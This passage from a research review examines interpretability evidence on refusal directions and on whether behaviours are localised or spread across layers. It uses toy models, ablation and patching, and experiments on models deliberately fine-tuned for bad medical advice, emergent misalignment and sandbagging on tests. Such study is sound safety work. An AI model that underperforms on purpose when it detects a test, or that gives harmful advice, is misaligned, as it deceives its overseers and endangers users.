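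Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, used closely matched prompts and found evidence for a shared control. Each of their 213 sets contained a question the model couldn't answer, a similar question it should refuse for safety reasons, and a harmless version of each. Using separate harmless versions avoids the problem of a shared baseline.

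The two refusal directions had a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. Son and colleagues also report that each direction had a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the line halfway between them, but this follows from the cosine and adds no further evidence. Two unit vectors with cosine c always have a component of √((1 + c)/2) along that line, which is 0.71 even when they are perpendicular.

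The parts specific to each kind of refusal separated sharply only in the last layers. Son and colleagues suggest that the model first selects refusal and then the reason for it. Adding the directions to hidden states generally increased refusals of harmless prompts, but much more in Llama than in Gemma, so the behavioural evidence is weaker than the geometric evidence.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the hidden state at the last token of the user's request mainly reflects whether the request is harmful, while the one at the last token before the reply reflects whether the model will refuse. To test the difference, they added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the typical answer from "No" to "Certainly", whereas steering along the refusal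 direction left it at "No". The harmfulness directions also varied more between kinds of risk than the refusal directions did, as one would expect if different kinds of harm lead to refusal through a shared mechanism.

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, argue for separate circuits. They compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt contains. The two refusal directions were about 75° apart in Gemma 2 9B, and disabling the latents associated with one kind mostly affected that kind. Edits aimed at questions about the model began to have an effect at an earlier layer than edits aimed at harmful requests.

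Two triggers could also develop at different layers before reaching a shared control. At the latest layer tested, the edit aimed at harmful requests affected both kinds of refusal, which suggests the triggers had merged by then. Khindkar and Povarova used only 10 to 20 prompts per category for these tests, so small differences between layers may be due to chance.

Their clearest result came when they added the harmful-request direction to questions about the model. The model kept refusing, but its use of words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size gave 1.13 to 2.16. As in the study by Joad and colleagues, the direction changed how the model refused.

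It seems more likely that different triggers activate a shared refusal control, because this explains why different directions have such similar effects and why the reasons for refusing diverge late. But the models may also have other mechanisms that these tests could not distinguish from triggers.

### Few directions do not mean few layers

The number of directions a behaviour uses at one layer is separate from the number of layers that contribute to it. Suppose each of 20 layers adds 0.05 to the hidden state along the same refusal direction. The total after the last layer is 1, all in one dimension, but disabling any one layer leaves 0.95. Conversely, a single MLP could write along five perpendicular directions. Finding a single refusal direction or a five-dimensional cone is therefore not evidence of how many layers produce refusal.

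Comparing directions at only one layer can also be misleading. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) compared refusal directions for different languages within a model. At the layer chosen for English, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one, with a cosine of about −0.01. But the refusal signal for Bashkir was strongest five to ten layers later, so the cosine may be small partly because the chosen layer was too early for Bashkir.

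## What it means for a behaviour to be spread across layers

A behaviour is spread across layers if no edit at a single layer removes it but a joint edit of several layers does. Until someone finds such a joint edit, the single-layer edits may have failed because the researchers edited the wrong thing.

The definition does not specify the kind of edit, how much of the behaviour has to disappear, or how many layers count as a joint edit. Each of these choices can change whether a behaviour counts as spread across layers, even in a model small enough to work out by hand.

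### Four models with four layers

Suppose a model has four layers, and its hidden state starts with no component along a direction u. The model shows the behaviour if the component along u is at least 0.6 after layer 4. Here are four ways to get there:

- **Single writer:** Layer 2 adds 1 along u, and the other layers add nothing.
- **Copies:** Each layer adds 1, so any one of them would be enough.
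- **Shares:** Each layer adds 0.25.
- **Rebuilding:** Layer 2 adds 1, which it computes from a source stored along another direction. Layer 3 then adds whatever is missing compared with the source, which is normally nothing.

One possible edit is to silence a layer by multiplying its output by zero before it enters the residual stream. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) does this to individual attention heads and MLPs. Later layers then run without that output, so the edit also removes its indirect effects. Another is to ablate the direction u, after one layer or after all of them.

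The table shows the component along u after layer 4. The behaviour stops if it is below 0.6.

| | No edit | Layer 2 silenced | Ablation after layer 2 | Ablation after layer 4 | Ablation after every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single writer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Shares | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Rebuilding | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Silencing layer 2 stops the behaviour in the single-writer model. In the other three models, silencing any single layer leaves the behaviour in place, so by this test it is spread across layers. To stop it, one has to silence any two layers at once in the model with shares, layers 2 and 3 in the model with rebuilding, and all four layers in the model with copies. But ablation after layer 4 stops the behaviour in all four models, so by that test it isn't spread in any of them.

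The reverse experiment, in which all four layers are silenced and one is switched back on, shows whether the layers hold copies or shares. The component returns to 1 and the behaviour returns with it if they hold copies, but the component reaches only 0.25 if they hold shares.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes such cases as logic gates. Copies form an OR gate because one input is enough. Shares form an ADDER gate, whose output grows with each contribution. An AND gate needs all its inputs, and the shares would act like one if the threshold were 0.9. The paper proves that disrupting parts of a working run finds all the inputs to AND and ADDER gates but not to OR gates. Restoring parts of a disrupted run finds all the inputs to OR and ADDER gates but not to AND gates.

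Finding each layer's share by silencing one layer at a time also requires measuring the score, which falls from 1 to 0.75 each time. Someone who only counts how often the behaviour occurs would conclude that none of the four layers contributes to it.

### Why one late edit can be enough

Write aᵢ for the amount that layer i adds along u. Without any edit, the final component is

a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄

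Silencing layer 2 removes a₂. Ablation after layer 2 removes a₁ + a₂, because it deletes everything along u in the residual stream, whichever layer wrote it. This leaves a₃ + a₄, although the edit may change these amounts, as it does in the rebuilding model. Because ablation after layer 2 also removes a₁, it stops the behaviour in the shares model, but silencing layer 2 does not.

Even if dozens of layers contribute to a behaviour, a single edit near the end of the model can remove it, as long as those layers all write along the same direction and nothing before the edit uses the signal.

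Something similar may happen in Huginn, the looped model that adds the prompt's encoding back in before each pass. Wang and Reid deleted the direction of the concept each prompt was about. Deleting it in three late stretches of passes left 17 of 28 answers correct, as did deleting it only in the last stretch. Removing ten directions instead of one left 1 answer correct when done in all three stretches, none when done only in the last, and 27 when done only in the second-to-last. However, the directions they found are reliable for only one or two passes, so the earlier edits may have deleted a direction that no longer represented the concept.

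Ablating a direction at a late layer fails to stop a behaviour if an earlier layer has already used the value along that direction. Suppose layer 2 writes 1 along u, layer 3 copies this value to a perpendicular direction v, and the output depends only on v. Ablating u after layer 2 stops the behaviour, but ablating u after layer 4 has no effect because the value along v is still 1.

*Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) found that the layers at which removing information hurts accuracy depend on which information is removed. Its prompts combine three elements, A, B and C, of a concept that repeats in a cycle, as months do. The experiment subtracts part of the last token's hidden state at one layer. For every model and concept tested, subtracting the part that depends jointly on A and B hurt accuracy at earlier layers than subtracting the part that depends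 on all three. The models probably combine A with B first and then combine the result with C, after which they no longer need the intermediate result.

A late edit can also fail if the layers write along different directions. Suppose each of the four layers adds 0.25 along its own direction, all four directions are perpendicular, and the output depends on the sum of the four contributions. If researchers find a direction after layer 1 and ablate it after layer 4, the sum is still 0.75. If they instead use the direction of the average hidden state after layer 4, (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), ablating it removes all four contributions. The result therefore depends on both the layer where they find the direction and the layer where they ablate it.

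Ablating any single direction may not be enough to remove a behaviour if different prompts use different layers to produce it. Suppose the signal is (1, 0) for prompts that use one layer and (0, 1) for prompts that use another, and a later MLP triggers the behaviour whenever either entry is above 0.4. The average of the two signals points along (0.707, 0.707). Ablating that direction leaves (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), so the behaviour continues for both groups.

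Ablating at every layer prevents both rebuilding and early use of the signal, provided that the signal lies along a single direction. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) ablates its direction before attention, between attention and the MLP, and after the MLP in each layer. The middle ablation covers a point within each layer that concept scrubbing leaves unedited.

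*From Behavior to Mechanism* gives an example of such an edit in Llama 3.3 70B. Before the edit, the model asked for clarification on 42 of 100 short requests, such as one to comfort a bereaved friend. A direction was found at layer 40 using half the requests. Ablating it at all 80 layers reduced clarifying questions and similar non-answers on the other half from 21 of 50 to 9. With the halves swapped, the count fell from 23 to 5. Ablating a random direction instead gave counts of 19 and 23.

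This is good evidence that the direction matters, but it doesn't show that the behaviour is spread across layers, because the experiment had no single-layer ablation to compare with. The remaining cases could come from other directions, or from error in estimating this one from only 50 requests.

### A threshold missed by one point

Researchers often use a numerical rule to decide whether an effect in a real model is localised or distributed. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) applies one to "skills", each a set of 20 learned input vectors that makes a language model perform one edit, such as adding shipping to a total, when placed before a record. When two skills precede the same record, the model often leaves out the second. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters made the second skill's edit 99.5% of the time when that skill was alone, but only 9.7% when another skill came before it.

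Blocking attention from the rest of the input to the first skill restored the second. The researchers then blocked this attention in one third of the layers at a time. They call the effect localised if one third gives at least half the gain from blocking all layers and each of the other thirds gives less than a quarter, and distributed if no third reaches half. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

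| Model size | All layers blocked | Needed to reach half | First third only | Middle third only | Last third only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 44.2 | 22.1 | 39.4 | 7.2 | 0.2 |
| 7 billion parameters | 89.3 | 44.7 | 43.7 | 4.3 | 0.5 |

The 7B model counts as distributed because its first third of layers falls one point short of the 50% threshold. With a 45% threshold, the effect would have counted as localised. The first third also accounts for 90% of the sum of the three separate gains. The paper gives no confidence intervals for the separate thirds, so a one-point gap is weak support for either label.

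Skills also differ in ways the average doesn't show. Of the 18 combinations of skill and training run tested on the 7B model, nine were localised in the first third of the layers, and in eight no third reached half.

Comparing the separate gains with the joint gain is more informative. In the 7B model, the gains from blocking attention in each third of the layers separately add up to 48.5 points. Another 40.8 points appear only when attention is blocked in more than one third, as one would expect if the first skill can interfere through several groups of layers. In the smaller model, the separate gains add up to 46.8 points, slightly more than the joint gain, so there is no sign of such redundancy.

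However, the difference between the models may come partly from the edits. In the smaller model, the researchers stopped only the second skill's own vectors from attending to the first skill. In the 7B model, they also stopped all later tokens from doing so. The narrower edit gained only 33.0 points in the 7B model even when applied at every layer.

The labels "localised" and "distributed" also do not show where the original failure comes from. Blocking all attention to the first skill is equivalent to deleting it and leaving a gap of 20 positions, so it is unsurprising that the second skill works again. The paper therefore uses the labels only to describe the response to the edit.

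The same paper shows why failed searches are not enough to call a behaviour distributed. It reports attempts to repair a 7B model's failures on a separate set of tasks with digits by copying in hidden states from prompts that worked. Copying at a single layer succeeded in one of eight cases, and copying over a band of layers succeeded in one of five. No joint edit worked generally either, so the failures don't meet the definition of a spread behaviour, and their cause is unknown.

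### One layer, four layers or all of them

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, studied Laya, a 28-layer model that chooses between several options for a text. Each option has a short name and a description, and the model computes the option's score from a marker token placed before it. To test whether the model follows the name or the description, they moved every name onto another option's description. In 66.9% of 320 questions, a fine-tuned version chose the option with the correct name, even though its description was wrong.

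They then blocked attention from each marker to its own option's name.

| Layers blocked | Follows the name |
|---|---|
| None | 66.9% |
| 16 | about 26% |
| 12 to 15 | 56.6% |
| 14 to 17 | 16.2% |
| 16 to 19 | 15.0% |
| 18 to 21 | 51.6% |
| All 28 | 3.8% |

Blocking layers 14 to 17 did almost no general damage. With the names in their original places, accuracy fell from 90.3% to 90.0%. In the same layers, blocking attention from the markers to the question or to the text hardly changed how often the model followed the name.

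Blocking any single layer had less effect than blocking the four-layer window, so Khan and colleagues conclude that the model reads the name redundantly in several layers. But blocking layer 16 alone produced 81% of the window's effect and 65% of the effect of blocking all layers. Layer 16 would therefore meet the requirement in *When Skills Fail to Compose* that one part give half the full effect. The shortcut could be described as spread across layers or as mostly localised, depending on the criterion.

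The number of layers that must be blocked also depends on what counts as removing the shortcut. Halving it took one layer, getting it below 20% took four, and getting it below 10% took all 28.

Researchers commonly edit a window of four layers because editing a single layer often has little effect. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) found that editing individual layers had only marginal effects, so it switched to two-by-two blocks of hidden states. It avoided larger blocks because they might exaggerate how localised the computation is.

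Patching a wide window of neighbouring layers together can make a weak concentration of effects look like a clear location. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared the effect of restoring several neighbouring MLP layers together with the sum of the effects of restoring each separately. The joint edit typically had a peak at least 20% higher. In GPT-2 XL, single-layer edits gave only a weak peak around layer 15, which became more pronounced as the window grew.

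In the shares model, silencing any one layer leaves the behaviour in place but silencing two stops it, so the joint effect on behaviour exceeds the sum of the separate effects, which is zero. The two layers could have different roles, with one writing the signal and the other rebuilding it. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which restores windows of two and four layers in models that read charts, likewise warns against inferring that every layer in an effective window performs the same operation.

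Wider bands of layers are not always more effective. In *When Skills Fail to Compose*, copying states across a band of layers repaired a failure in only one case, where copying layers 4 to 7 raised accuracy from 0.6% to 11.2%. In the examples used to choose the band, widening it to 14 layers eliminated the gain. The copied states came from a prompt that required only the first skill, so copying too many of them makes the model give that prompt's answer instead of combining the two skills.

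The number of layers needed also depends on how much researchers change within each layer. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) compared editing neurons (individual entries of a model's internal vectors) in a single layer with editing the same number across layers. Over 12 tasks, a single layer was enough when 64 or more neurons were edited. With fewer, spreading the edit across layers gave substantially better accuracy. The comparison tests which edits can produce a result, so it doesn't show how many layers the model normally uses.

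### Silencing and copying give different answers

In Laya, blocking the markers' attention to the names at layer 16 lowered the shortcut rate by 41.2 points. Khan and colleagues also disabled all 16 attention heads in a layer, one layer at a time, by replacing each head's output with its average. This lowered the rate by less than five points at layer 16 and had its largest effect at layer 12, where the rate fell to 54.7%.

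These results are compatible because the markers read both names and descriptions in the same layers. Suppose layer 16 adds 3 points to the option with the correct name and 3 to the option with the correct description. Blocking only the name removes its 3 points, so the option with the correct description scores higher. Disabling the whole layer removes both contributions and leaves the difference between the scores unchanged. In line with this, blocking the descriptions in layers 14 to 17 raised the shortcut rate to 86.2%.

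The name signal is also more concentrated in certain layers than in certain heads. No single head changed the shortcut rate by more than 8.8 points. On two kinds of question not used to choose the heads, disabling the ten most important heads lowered the rate only from 75.0% to 66.9%. Disabling 80 lowered it to 29.4%, but accuracy with the original names fell from 90.3% to 41.9%, so those heads must be involved in much more than reading names.

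Copying hidden states gives a different result again. Khan and colleagues ran each question with the names in their original places, then copied some of the hidden states into a run with the names moved. The table shows how much of the correct option's lead this restored, where 1 means all of it. It covers the two kinds of question they had not used to choose the heads.

| States copied after layer | Markers | Names |
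|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.03 | 0.87 |
| 16 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| 24 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Copying the markers early has almost no effect, because they still read the moved names in later layers. Copying them after layer 24 fully restores the choice, so a single late edit is enough even though the markers collect the name over several layers. Copying the names has the opposite pattern, because the markers have already read them by layer 24.

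These edits replaced whole hidden states, so they don't show whether the name signal lies along one direction. Khan and colleagues also tried deleting a probe's direction from the markers in windows of four layers, and the shortcut rate didn't change. But this deletion changed the option scores even less than deleting a random direction, so the result is weak evidence about how the model stores the signal.

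Different edits to the same components can have different effects. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) used activation patching to find components that restore an answer, then set those components to zero together. For patching, an effect of 1 normally means complete recovery. The measured effects of the two edits differed by at least 0.224 in all five cases, and by 0.852 in one.

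The layer that seems most important can also depend on what researchers measure after the edit. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) looked for the source of loops in which a model repeats the same text. In the model E2B, ablations measured on a single token had the strongest effect at layers 13 to 15, where the model writes the repeated token most directly, but the edit that worked best over whole responses was at layers 10 and 12. A test on one token can show where the model settles on the repeated token, but an edit that prevents loops has to change whether the response enters one.

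## Fine-tuned behaviours that removing one direction leaves in place

The exploratory experiment that found a six-layer gap for personality traits also tested repairs on two chat models fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. In one of them, deleting a direction raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 10 out of 36. Copying in the outputs of 17 attention heads from the same model before this fine-tuning raised it to 27. The researcher concluded that the behaviour is too spread out to be repaired by removing one direction. The results are consistent with that conclusion but also with others, and several other fine-tuned behaviours respond much better to edits along a single direction.

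### Searching for the heads behind bad medical advice

Both models come from a public collection of models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. Most of the work used a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. Its fine-tuning left the original weights alone and trained a small addition to them, known as a LoRA adapter. The researcher describes this adapter as having rank 1 and changing only the matrix W₂ through which an MLP writes to the residual stream:

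new W₂ = W₂ + c · p qᵀ

If x is the vector of values that W₂ multiplies, the MLP's output changes by c(q·x)p. The size of the change depends on the text, but it always lies along p. Later layers respond to p nonlinearly, so the change may lie along many directions by the time the model answers, and deleting a single direction may not undo most of the training.

The experiment used activation patching between two models instead of two prompts. It ran both models on the same question and copied parts of the clean model's activity into the fine-tuned one. The smallest part it copied was either the output of one attention head or an eighth of the neurons in one MLP. With 28 heads and eight MLP slices in each of 28 layers, there were 1,008 such units, and a search narrowed them down:

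1. Rank all units by how much the adapter changed their weights, and keep the top 200.
2. Copy each of these on its own and measure how far it moves the model towards the safe answer on multiple-choice medical questions. Keep only units whose effect is far above the median.
3. Score those units on school science questions too, to detect copies that change the model's general performance.
4. Build up a set one unit at a time, starting with the best. Rescore the whole set after each addition, and keep the new unit only if the medical score improves and the science score stays within a limit.

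The search ended with 17 heads in layers 12 to 19 and no MLP slices. A head can matter even if the adapter didn't change its weights, because its input includes the outputs of earlier MLPs. Replacing the head's output with the clean output stops the head from passing on what those MLPs added.

The first step seems inconsistent with an adapter that changed only MLPs, because every head would then score zero in a ranking by weight change, and MLP slices should have come first. The description of either the adapter or the ranking must be incomplete. Weight change was also a poor guide to the effect on behaviour, since their rank correlation was slightly negative (−0.167). The search may therefore have missed important units among the 808 it discarded at the start.

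### Thirty-six questions and a blind judge

To compare methods, the researcher had a separate language model judge written answers to 36 medical questions that the search had not used. For each question, the judge received seven answers in random order, without being told which method had produced each one, and rated each answer safe, borderline or unsafe.

| Method | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
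|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| 17 heads copied from the clean model | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Three safe example answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| One direction deleted | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Instruction to be cautious | 10 | 3 | 23 |
| One crosscoder feature edited | 1 | 4 | 31 |

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once to find features that only one of them has. Here it found no feature specific enough to the fine-tuned model, and the closest candidate responded to chat formatting.

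Copying the heads changed the content of the advice. The repaired model calculated doses from a child's weight, whereas the fine-tuned model had given a flat 500 mg. The repaired model also identified chest tightness after one flight of stairs as a possible heart problem.

With 36 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the share of safe answers is 16% to 44% after deletion and 59% to 86% after copying, so copying almost certainly did better on questions of this kind. It's less certain that deletion did better than no edit, for which the interval is 3% to 22%. These intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of questions. The experiment used one fine-tuned model per architecture and one random seed, and no clinician checked the ratings.

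The random control is also limited, because the judge scored no answers from a model with random units copied in. On the multiple-choice questions, the 17 heads raised the safe answer's lead by 8.0 logits (the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities), compared with 1.5 for 17 random units. The 17 heads also raised the correct answer's lead on the science questions by 4.3 logits, compared with 0.2 for the random units. Science accuracy stayed at 100%, but some of the medical gain may come from a general change in how strongly the model prefers correct answers.

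The method nearly failed on the second model, a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The limit on changes to the science score, which had worked for Qwen, made the search reject almost everything and stop at five units. After trying 13 settings, the researcher loosened the limit and got a set of 14 units, which raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the clean Llama model.

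### Deleting and adding the direction

The researcher found the direction by running the same medical prompts through the clean and fine-tuned Qwen models and taking the difference between their average hidden states at each layer. A probe trained to distinguish the two models' states gave almost exactly the same direction.

The direction was deleted either at the single best layer, layer 15, or at every layer. Science accuracy was 100% after the first deletion and 89% after the second, so deleting at every layer did some general damage. A 15-question test also covered the reverse edit, which added the direction to the clean model at layer 15, scaled to half the length of a typical hidden state.

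| Model | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Fine-tuned, direction deleted | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Clean, direction added | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Clean, random direction added | 12 | 2 | 1 |

The results include only one set of judged answers for deletion, with no indication of which of the two forms produced it. So they don't show whether deleting the direction everywhere works better than deleting it once, which is the comparison that matters most for a claim about layers.

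Adding the direction to the clean model cut the safe answer's lead on the multiple-choice questions from 25.1 logits to −0.2, while a random direction of the same size cut it only to 19.9. But when the clean model wrote its own answers, only two of 15 were unsafe, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model. A lead of −0.2 is close to a tie, with a probability of 45% for the safe option and 55% for the unsafe one. A model that gives the two options nearly equal probability may well still give safe advice when it writes freely.

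The choice of layer probably doesn't explain the failure. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tested steering along differences between fine-tuned and original models at four depths in two small models. Steering worked best at the middle layer, and layer 15 is near the middle of Qwen.

The researcher suspects that the fine-tuning overrode the safe behaviour without removing it. Repair would then be easy, because the original weights still produce safe answers once something weakens the adapter's influence. In support of this, three safe examples in the prompt brought back most of the safe answers without any edit to the model. The researcher's guess is that installing the fine-tuned behaviour would be harder, because there may be no compact mechanism to add.

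### Whether the bad advice is spread across layers

Copying 17 heads across layers 12 to 19 from the clean model removes most of the bad advice, but there is no good evidence that this requires editing more than one layer. The experiment deleted one direction at one layer, but it didn't copy all of a layer's heads or a whole hidden state from the clean model. Copying the hidden states after layer 19 would include the effects of all 17 heads and would probably restore most of the safe answers.

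The researcher also suggests that copying won because the set could include many units that do nothing individually. The search can't have found such units because its second step rejected every unit without a clear effect of its own.

More importantly, copying head outputs from the clean model supplies information that deleting a direction does not. Each head in this Qwen model outputs 128 numbers per token, so copying 17 heads supplies 2,176 numbers per token, all of which the clean model computed for the same question. Deleting a direction only removes one number per token at each edited layer. Copying the output of every head and every MLP would reproduce the clean model.

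Deletion can also overshoot. Suppose that on one question the component along the direction u is 5 in the clean model and 7 in the fine-tuned one, and on another question it is 3 and 5. Deletion sets it to 0 in both cases, which is further from the clean value than before, and it erases the difference between the questions. A fairer comparison would copy only this component:

h' = h + ((h_clean − h)·u)u

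This gives 5 on the first question and 3 on the second. If the model still gave as much unsafe advice after that edit, part of the cause would have to lie outside u. A reverse test would replace the outputs of the 17 heads with their averages, which would disrupt the heads without supplying the clean model's answer.

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), which examines why language models write a wrong minus sign in mathematics, compares the same edit at one layer and at several. Deleting the direction for the sign at any one layer had almost no effect, except at the last few layers in Llama, which amplify it. Deleting it at five layers together lowered the wrong sign's lead by 4.25 and 7.09 logits on two tasks in Llama, and by 2.52 on one task in Qwen. Each drop was larger than any from 40 matched random sets of five layers. This is much better evidence that the signal is spread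 across layers, because the joint and single edits differ only in the number of layers. However, the result held only in some models, and these models had not been fine-tuned to make the error.

Even if a behaviour survived deleting a direction everywhere, the direction might be the wrong one. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) looked for directions behind empathy in three chat models and deleted them at every layer and token. With one exception in Gemma, the deletions had no large effect on automated empathy scores compared with deleting random directions. Adding the directions hardly changed the scores either. With only 15 prompts, the test could have missed a modest effect, but most likely the directions reflect empathy without controlling it. The medical direction does seem to control part of the bad advice, but it may still be the wrong direction for the rest.

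### Persona features and emergent misalignment

One feature is often enough to control emergent misalignment, the misbehaviour on unrelated subjects that can follow narrow fine-tuning. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to compare hidden states before and after fine-tuning, and found several "misaligned persona" latents. The one with the strongest effect, latent 10, which they call the toxic persona latent, activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in the training data and on prompts that use role-play to try to make a model drop its rules.

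Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated this kind of search in four open-weight models. Steering along single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and returned misaligned models to near their original rates of misaligned answers. Fine-tuning had changed many features, strengthening those for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakening those for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant. Steering along one feature can therefore still affect a behaviour when fine-tuning has changed many.

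These results can be consistent with the medical experiment, because steering away from a feature can push its contribution below zero, whereas deleting it only brings the contribution to zero. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever a score exceeds 0.5, and the score is 1, with 0.3 from the feature and 0.7 from elsewhere. Deleting the feature leaves 0.7, so the misbehaviour continues. Steering far enough away from the feature to lower the score by 0.6 leaves 0.4, so the misbehaviour stops. Successful steering therefore shows that the push can outweigh any other causes, but doesn't rule them out.

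The two lines of work also tested different kinds of question. The 36 medical questions were in the subject the model had been trained on, while emergent misalignment concerns subjects outside the training data. A model could represent a general tendency to misbehave along one direction, while its learned medical errors are stored in many places. Removing the direction would then fix its answers about politics or money but leave much of the bad medical advice. Testing one edit on both kinds of question would show whether this is the case.

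A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, offers another explanation for the failed attempt to install bad medical advice. Persona features could push models towards misalignment or away from it, but many of the features that best repaired a misaligned model had little power to misalign a good one. OpenAI describes these features as protective, and some of them relate to answering questions or giving advice. If the medical direction mostly reflects the loss of such features, adding it to the clean model would weaken the model's protection without pushing it to give bad advice. That could happen whether or not the behaviour was spread across many layers.

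Wang and colleagues also restored alignment by fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples. This fits the idea that the original behaviour is still there and easy to recover. But fine-tuning can change weights throughout a model, so the result doesn't show where the misbehaviour came from.

### A direction for asking clarifying questions

The direction in Llama 3.3 70B that leads it to ask for clarification passed the test that the medical direction failed. This habit came from Meta's general training rather than a narrow fine-tune. *From Behavior to Mechanism* reports the effect of adding different multiples of the direction at layer 40, where the median length of a hidden state is 12.1. The table shows how often the model responded to 50 requests by asking for clarification or giving a similar non-answer.

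| Amount added | Non-answers |
|---|---|
| −12 | 0% |
| −6 | 4% |
| −3 | 16% |
| 0 | 40% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 6 | 60% |
| 12 | 86% |

Pushing the hidden state along this direction is therefore nearly sufficient to produce the behaviour, although the strongest pushes had as large a norm as the hidden state. The text stayed fluent even at those strengths.

Deleting the direction at all 80 layers, as described earlier, removed fewer non-answers than a push of −12, which left none. With deletion, 14 of these requests changed from a non-answer to an answer and two changed the other way. In the other half, 18 changed to an answer and none changed the other way. Some non-answers remained in both halves. As in the example with a score of 1, a strong push can overcome causes that deletion does not affect.

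Error in the estimated direction may explain some of the cases where the behaviour survived. The directions fitted on the two halves have a cosine similarity of 0.82. If both are noisy estimates of the same true direction, with independent errors of equal size, each has a cosine similarity of √0.82, or about 0.91, with the true direction. Removing such an estimate leaves a remainder 42% as long as the original signal, and the remainder's component along the true direction is 18% of the original. This could keep some requests above the model's threshold without any second mechanism.

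A probe on Llama's hidden states predicted whether the model would give a non-answer, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.87. But a probe on a 1-billion-parameter model that had never produced these responses reached 0.72. Much of the first probe's accuracy probably came from detecting that the request was ambiguous, which any competent model would represent.

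### Models trained to underperform in tests

To find ways of detecting and removing sandbagging, some researchers fine-tune models to do worse when a question looks like part of a test than when it seems to come from an ordinary user. *How Language Models Learn to Deceive* reports that ablating three MLP layers together eliminated the behaviour, raising test accuracy by 79 percentage points without harming performance in ordinary use. Steering with a linear probe had half the effect. The joint ablation alone doesn't show that the behaviour is spread across layers, because ablating fewer of them might have been enough.

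*Routing Subspaces*, an anonymous conference submission, comes closer to that test. Its main experiments copy the outputs of attention layers from the original Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, into the fine-tuned version. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy this recovered, where 1 means all of it.

| Attention layers copied | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| 14 | 0.24 |
| 15 | −0.06 |
| 16 | 0.12 |
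| 17 | 0.35 |
| 14 to 17 | 0.94 |
| 12 to 17 | 1.12 |

No single layer recovers much more than a third, and the four separate effects add up to only 0.65. By this test, the behaviour is spread across a narrow band of layers. The individual values are rough because they come from 48 pairs of prompts.

Deleting one direction at each of four layers was nevertheless enough to remove almost all of the model's drop in accuracy on questions framed as tests. Each direction was the difference between the average hidden states for questions framed as tests and those for questions framed as ordinary use. Deleting these directions raised accuracy on the test questions from 16.3% to 44.0%, compared with 44.7% in ordinary use. Deleting random directions left accuracy at 16.0%, and edits at an earlier and a later layer did little to close the gap.

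Deleting the direction at layer 17 alone changed accuracy only modestly, even though it also removes anything that layers 14 to 16 wrote along that direction. Those layers may write along slightly different directions, or the model may use their signal before the end of layer 17. The single-layer edit did shift the model's raw scores considerably, so accuracy may have missed part of its effect, because it depends only on which answer ranks first.

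A wider comparison, across four models and three behaviours (underperformance, sycophancy and refusal), used a stronger edit that reverses the component along the direction instead of deleting it. A component of 3 becomes −3, so the edit can overcome other causes of the behaviour in the same way as steering. It reduced the difference between test and ordinary use in 10 of the 12 cases.

Both failures involved sycophancy. In Llama 3 8B, the edit had no effect. In Gemma 2 9B, it reduced the difference only from 0.692 to 0.679, but in a smaller test, making the edit two layers earlier reduced the difference from 0.670 to 0.300. Someone who had tried only the original location might have concluded that the behaviour needed many directions. The original location also worked much better in the smaller test, reducing the difference to 0.390. The paper doesn't explain why, so these figures need checking.

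As in the four small models, stopping layers from writing a signal can do less than deleting the signal afterwards. In Llama, changing the weights of layers 17 to 20 to stop them writing along the direction reduced underperformance only from 42.5 to 40.0 points. Reversing the component along that direction in the hidden states at the same layers reduced it from 41.8 to 6.8. Copying had located the signal mainly in layers 14 to 17, so the weight edit probably came too late to prevent most of the writing, while the edit to the hidden states could still change what the earlier layers had written.

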